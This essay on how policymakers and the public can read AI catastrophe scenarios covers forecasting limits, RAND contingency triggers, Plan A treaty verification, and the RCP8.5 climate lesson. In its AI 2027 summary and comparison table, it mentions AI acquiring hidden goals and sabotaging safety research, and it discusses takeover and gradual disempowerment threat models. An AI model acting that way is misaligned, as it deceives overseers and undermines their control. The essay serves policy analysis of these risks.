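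A forecaster could count similar cases, but the cases people suggest, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligence. She could use a theory, as astronomers do when they use physics to extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to large ones, but there is no such theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. Or she could rely on her judgement, but people's judgements differ enormously. In a 2022 tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

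They argue that a good track record doesn't show who is right, because scores barely penalise people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who is always right and another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. Telling the two apart would take around 100 million forecasts with one common scoring rule and a trillion with another.

Those figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough under the first rule, and only the thousand or so with a true chance below 1% would matter. The second forecaster says 1% for all of these, so she expects about ten of the events to happen, but about five do. Researchers could detect this habit if they asked enough questions about rare events. They would still learn little about extinction, because it resembles none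 of those events.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers or take up forecasting. Officials also interpret the numbers very differently. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, presented her own estimate of 15% as a sign of optimism.

The best reply, from a reader's comment under the essay, is that uncertainty also weakens the essay's own argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

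Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic government shouldn't limit people's freedom based on a belief that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who proposes such limits has to justify the risk estimates behind them. This is a serious argument against banning freely available AI models. It is much weaker against stockpiling vaccines, which costs money but doesn't limit anyone's freedom.

A government can also make some decisions without trusting anyone's frequency. The minister could ask underwriters only for the loss, which they are better at estimating, and then work out how common the event would have to be for a precaution to pay for itself. Suppose the epidemic would cost $500 billion and a precaution would halve its frequency:

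| Cost of the precaution per year | Worth paying if the epidemic would otherwise happen more often than |
|---|---|
| $50 million | Once in 5,000 years |
| $500 million | Once in 500 years |
| $50 billion | Once in 5 years |

If the underwriters estimate the risk at once in a thousand years but could be wrong by a factor of four either way, the cheapest precaution is worth buying and the most expensive isn't, anywhere in that range. Whether the middle-priced one is worth buying depends on a more exact number, which nobody can defend.

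## How should policymakers and the public read an AI catastrophe scenario?

Officials often have to act on a scenario without a defensible estimate of its probability. Three publications, from RAND, the Brookings Institution (a Washington think tank), and the *AI 2027* team, give advice on how to do this. All three warn against relying on a single story, but they disagree about how far a useful story may depart from the present and how much detail it needs.

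### Contingency plans and triggers

Sarma and colleagues, in their 2026 RAND report, want officials to use AGI forecasts to structure contingency plans. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They look for futures that are plausible, would matter a great deal, and would catch them unprepared. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat the early arrival of AGI the same way.

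They also want each plan to include triggers. Their examples include an AI system completing a several-week software project by itself and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI is decades away. Different policies need different triggers. Security measures should respond to what a model can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and pay, though a government needs years to pass the laws and set up the programmes.

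Sarma and colleagues caution against trip wires that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to stay difficult for years, yet policy hardly changed, partly because people disagreed about what each result meant. A more realistic trip wire would commit officials to a review. This commitment is weak, since officials who dislike the review's conclusion can ignore it. It helps to decide beforehand who will carry out the review and which options they must consider.

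Language models wrote most of the RAND report. Human researchers directed them, checked the drafts and corrected errors, including citations of papers that don't exist. The report summarizes other people's work and still contains at least one inconsistency. One chapter gives a top score of roughly 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, while a table in the next chapter puts the best models well below expert level on it. The general advice doesn't depend on such figures, but the table needs checking before anyone copies it into a plan.

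### The danger of one frightening story

In the Brookings paper *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) accept that governments need imagination. American agencies had warnings before September 2001 that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but found the plot too unlikely to act on. When probabilities are tiny or unknown, Montgomery and Nelson see value in what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls *possibilistic thinking*, in which planners consider how bad an event would be rather than how likely it is. For example, the 2001 exercise Dark Winter simulated a smallpox attack on the United States. It showed that hospitals had no spare capacity and that state and federal officials would clash, and both problems would matter in any large epidemic.

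Planners who work from a single scenario tend to judge everything else by it, and a frightening scenario can make them ignore probability altogether. Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, even though a war was very unlikely to start that way. Planning for surprise encouraged the military to keep missiles ready to launch at once, which made an accidental launch more likely. Montgomery and Nelson also cite the "one percent doctrine", under which American officials treated a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty, and blame it for the fixation on Iraq's supposed weapons.

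They also tell authors to avoid heroic assumptions, such as AI methods that don't exist yet or an enemy that adopts new technology perfectly. The advice about adoption has held up better, because armies and companies still take years to buy, test and learn to use new systems. But Kokotajlo's 2021 story correctly described AI models reasoning step by step in text before this was an established method, so a reader who strictly applied the advice about methods would have marked it down for one of its best predictions. Listing every assumption that goes beyond present technology would be more useful than forbidding them.

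### Writing the policy into the story

The third piece of advice is for people who propose policies. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges them to write a plausible scenario in which their proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer has to work out what happens next and whether every company and government is acting in its own best interest. If the writer can't produce such a scenario, the proposal is probably in trouble, though producing one is only a minimum test.

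Suppose somebody proposes retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI, because retraining helped with earlier technologies. In a scenario where AI can do all office work, those workers retrain for manual jobs, and the writer has to say how long AI researchers take to automate those jobs too. Supporters of "Beat China to AGI" face a similar difficulty, because they rarely say what the winner would do in the year before China caught up.

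The method can also show that a policy doesn't address the main danger. A law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause might prevent some reckless products, but it would do little in *AI 2027* when OpenBrain has to choose between using an AI it doesn't trust and losing its lead to DeepCent. The AI Futures Project accepts that a supporter of the law may have a different danger in mind, such as criminals misusing AI, and the two sides can then argue about which scenario is more plausible.

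The team used the method on its own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it published on 9 July 2026. In this story the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. While writing it, the team wanted the two countries to pause before either had a superhuman coder, but realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and that much of this technology didn't exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and moved verification up their list of real policy priorities.

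Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of Plan A but isn't a named author, describes its treaty in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Both countries find their existing AI chips, move them to data centres that the other side can inspect, and control where new chips go. The plan assumes that each side will cheat as much as it can. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The countries therefore have to achieve what they want from the treaty before a hidden project can succeed. A one-page summary calling for "a verified pause" could easily have omitted this deadline.

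The weakest part of the plan is how it begins. Alexander says that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries behave as they really might. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the story leaves out the possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies, which could be popular and wouldn't require a deal with China. Another doubted that leaders follow their country's interests closely enough for the method to work. *Plan A* is therefore a better test of whether the treaty would hold than of whether anyone would sign it.

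The AI Futures Project lists four costs of its method:

- Readers get stuck on details, because a story doesn't show which ones matter or how confident the authors are in each.
- A scenario takes much longer to read than a list of principles, and officials are busy.
- Writing something concrete can make the author more confident while she is still confused about parts she skipped.
- Authors and readers can become too attached to one scenario. The team calls this perhaps the biggest risk, and recommends policies that would also work in many other futures.

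The last item is also Montgomery and Nelson's main worry. They warn that each added detail makes a story seem more likely, as it did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, whereas the AI Futures Project wants more detail. Both can be right, because detail helps people find the flaws in a plan but misleads them about how likely the story is. An official can use a long scenario to test a treaty and get probability estimates from someone who hasn't read the scenario.

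### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate scientists have already seen the effects of mislabeling a scenario. In 2011 researchers developed four pathways for greenhouse gases so that different teams could run their climate models on the same inputs. The highest was RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating in 2100. It would warm the world by nearly 5°C by the end of the century, according to Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*.

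In *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026), Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain that RCP8.5 was chosen by its designers to represent the high end of baseline scenarios, which assume no further effort to limit climate change. About nine in ten baselines had lower emissions. Yet many people came to present it as "business as usual", the most likely future without new policies. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

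The small number of pathways probably contributed too. *Forecasts of the trend in global-mean temperature to 2100* (2020) describes RCP8.5 as the only one of the four with business-as-usual conditions. A reader who sees only one future without climate policy can easily conclude that it shows what will happen without policy, although the research literature contains dozens of milder baselines. The same article quotes a 2011 paper on RCP8.5 that calls the pathway "a relatively conservative business as usual case", so the label wasn't only a mistake by outsiders.

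The correction took years. In 2017, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. In *Emissions* (2020), Hausfather and Peters urged researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out the scenarios for the next round of climate research in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They wrote that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions.

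The wrong label also inflated estimates of progress. Current policies lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, which is 1.7°C less than under RCP8.5. But it is only 0.7°C less than the average baseline of about 3.5°C, which Hausfather and colleagues consider a fairer guess at where the world was heading.

In May 2026 President Trump posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". RCP8.5's designers never offered it as a forecast, but years of careless use made the accusation easy to believe. Dropping the scenario doesn't rule out severe warming. The new high scenario leads to about 3.3°C, and IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the modellers' consortium, says warming could exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate responds more strongly than expected.

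Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities for their new scenarios, because experts don't agree on how to calculate them. But they say the highest and lowest should be less likely than those in between, which a journalist can repeat in one sentence. People who write AI scenarios could also say which of theirs are less likely. If nobody regulates AI in only one of five scenarios, and that one ends in disaster, readers may assume that disaster is the normal result of not regulating.

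### Seven questions for any scenario

A reader can check an AI catastrophe scenario by answering these questions, most of them in a few minutes:

1. *What kind of scenario is it?* It may be the authors' best guess, one of several futures for testing plans, a recommendation, or fiction. The preface usually says.
2. *What does it hold fixed?* In *Plan A*, for example, the American government makes only good decisions.
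3. *Which steps carry the conclusion?* Remove a step and see whether the ending still follows. If it does, an error in that step matters little.
4. *What probability do the authors give,* and is it for the exact story or for the outcome by any route?
5. *What else could lead to the same outcome?* A reader who has refuted one route hasn't refuted the others.
6. *What would people see early if it were happening?* The answer should be something that an outsider could observe.
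7. *Which policies would help even if the story is wrong,* and which would do damage? Missiles on constant alert made sense only in the surprise-attack story, and were dangerous in the others.

Here are brief answers for *AI 2027* and for gradual disempowerment:

| Question | *AI 2027* | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Scenario forecast from April 2025 | Interacting-technologies account, with no dated plot |
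| Held fixed | A close race with China; no long halt by governments | AI can replace most human work; competition punishes those who keep people in charge |
| Steps that carry the conclusion | AI greatly speeds up AI research, acquires hidden goals, and people ignore the warnings | People lose their leverage as workers and taxpayers, and even owners lose control |
| Probability | Exact story "extremely unlikely"; the authors publish and revise dates for its milestones | No agreed figure |
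| Other routes to the outcome | Careless development without a race; a different weapon | A coup or a monopoly that uses AI |
| Early signs | A superhuman coder, stolen model weights, an AI caught sabotaging safety research | A falling share of national income paid as wages, governments that rely on AI companies for taxes |
| Policies that help anyway | Better security, independent testing, research on verification | Stronger unemployment insurance, competition law, staff who can run essential services by hand |

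*AI 2027* gives planners dated triggers, and the order of events and the gaps between them are useful even if the dates are wrong. In the story, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder. According to Alexander, the technology for verifying a treaty would take one to two years to prepare. A government that waited for the superhuman coder before starting that work would be too late, and could still be too late if the gap were twice as long. Governments could therefore use the coder's arrival as a trigger for opening negotiations, but they would need to start the verification research earlier.

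Officials should also respond when a trigger isn't met. If 2028 ends without a superhuman coder, they should review measures that made sense only if one was coming soon. They also need a way to tell whether a trigger has been met. The companies are best placed to see how much of their research AI is doing, but Sarma and colleagues point out that competition gives each of them a reason not to share the figures. Officials who choose this trigger therefore have to arrange for companies to report the figures first.

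Gradual disempowerment provides only slow indicators. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI reduces the share of national income paid as wages by half a percentage point a year, while ordinary fluctuations move it by about a point either way. One bad year is then weak evidence of a trend. After five years the share has fallen by two and a half points, which is hard to explain as chance, though it could still have other causes, such as weaker unions. By then workers may have lost some of the influence they would need to reverse the trend. Planners can reduce this problem by watching several indicators together and preparing the response before any of them is conclusive.

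### What officials need, and what everyone else needs

An official needs several scenarios because her plan has to work even if any one of them doesn't happen. Montgomery and Nelson advise governments to commission a varied set, including some ordinary futures, and to have people with technical knowledge write them. For each plan, the official should know which triggers would change it, who watches for them, and how long the response would take. She can then compare how plans perform across the whole set without deciding which scenario she believes.

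Citizens and journalists, who don't have to write contingency plans, mostly need to know how a scenario is labelled, how likely it is and when it was last revised. Newspapers that compared the year in *AI 2027*'s title with its authors' later medians got the odds wrong, and people who called RCP8.5 "business as usual" got the label wrong. The date matters because scenarios become outdated while people are still citing them. Van Vuuren and colleagues note that in the previous round of climate research, several of the years the scenarios projected had already passed by the time the climate models finished running.

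A news report can usually explain what a scenario is and how likely its authors think it is in two sentences. For *AI 2027*, it could say: "In April 2025 five authors published their best guess at how AI might develop, including an ending in which it kills almost everyone. They consider the exact story extremely unlikely and have since revised its dates." If the authors gave no odds, the report should say so rather than leave readers to guess.

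Citizens can also use a scenario to question politicians. Alexander suggests treating *Plan A* as a minimum standard. When a candidate promises to ban data centres or retrain workers, voters can ask where the policy eventually leads and whether that is as good as *Plan A*. These are fair questions, but a hundred pages of detail will make almost any plan look better than a slogan, and the detail isn't evidence that the plan would work.

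### Choosing what to prepare for

One objection to this advice is that nobody can prepare for every plausible story, because authors can write new ones much faster than governments can build hospitals. Preparation also has downsides that are easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that only large companies can afford to follow, restrictions that weaken AI tools for defence, and research that never begins. They warn that anyone can justify almost any expense by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

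They favour investments that are useful in many futures, such as government experts who can test AI systems, or organisations that track what those systems can do. Suppose a ministry with an annual budget of $2 billion is considering ten scenarios, and a complete response to each costs $1 billion a year. It could pay for complete responses to two scenarios, which would leave it unprepared for the other eight. Or it could buy five measures at $400 million each. If each measure helps in four of the scenarios, the ministry would have an average of two useful measures per scenario.

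This doesn't always work, because partial defences are not enough against some dangers. Two measures may shorten a blackout but do nothing against an AI that can succeed by exploiting a single weakness. A planner facing that kind of danger may have to fund a complete response to one scenario and neglect others. She then has to judge how likely that scenario is.

She can often put off part of that decision by splitting the response into stages. Designing a vaccine factory, drafting an emergency law or testing a way to verify a treaty costs far less than the full programme and shortens the delay if a trigger later occurs. This favours steps that take a long time but cost little. Sarma and colleagues add that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready in time, so officials should start with the ones they can finish quickly.
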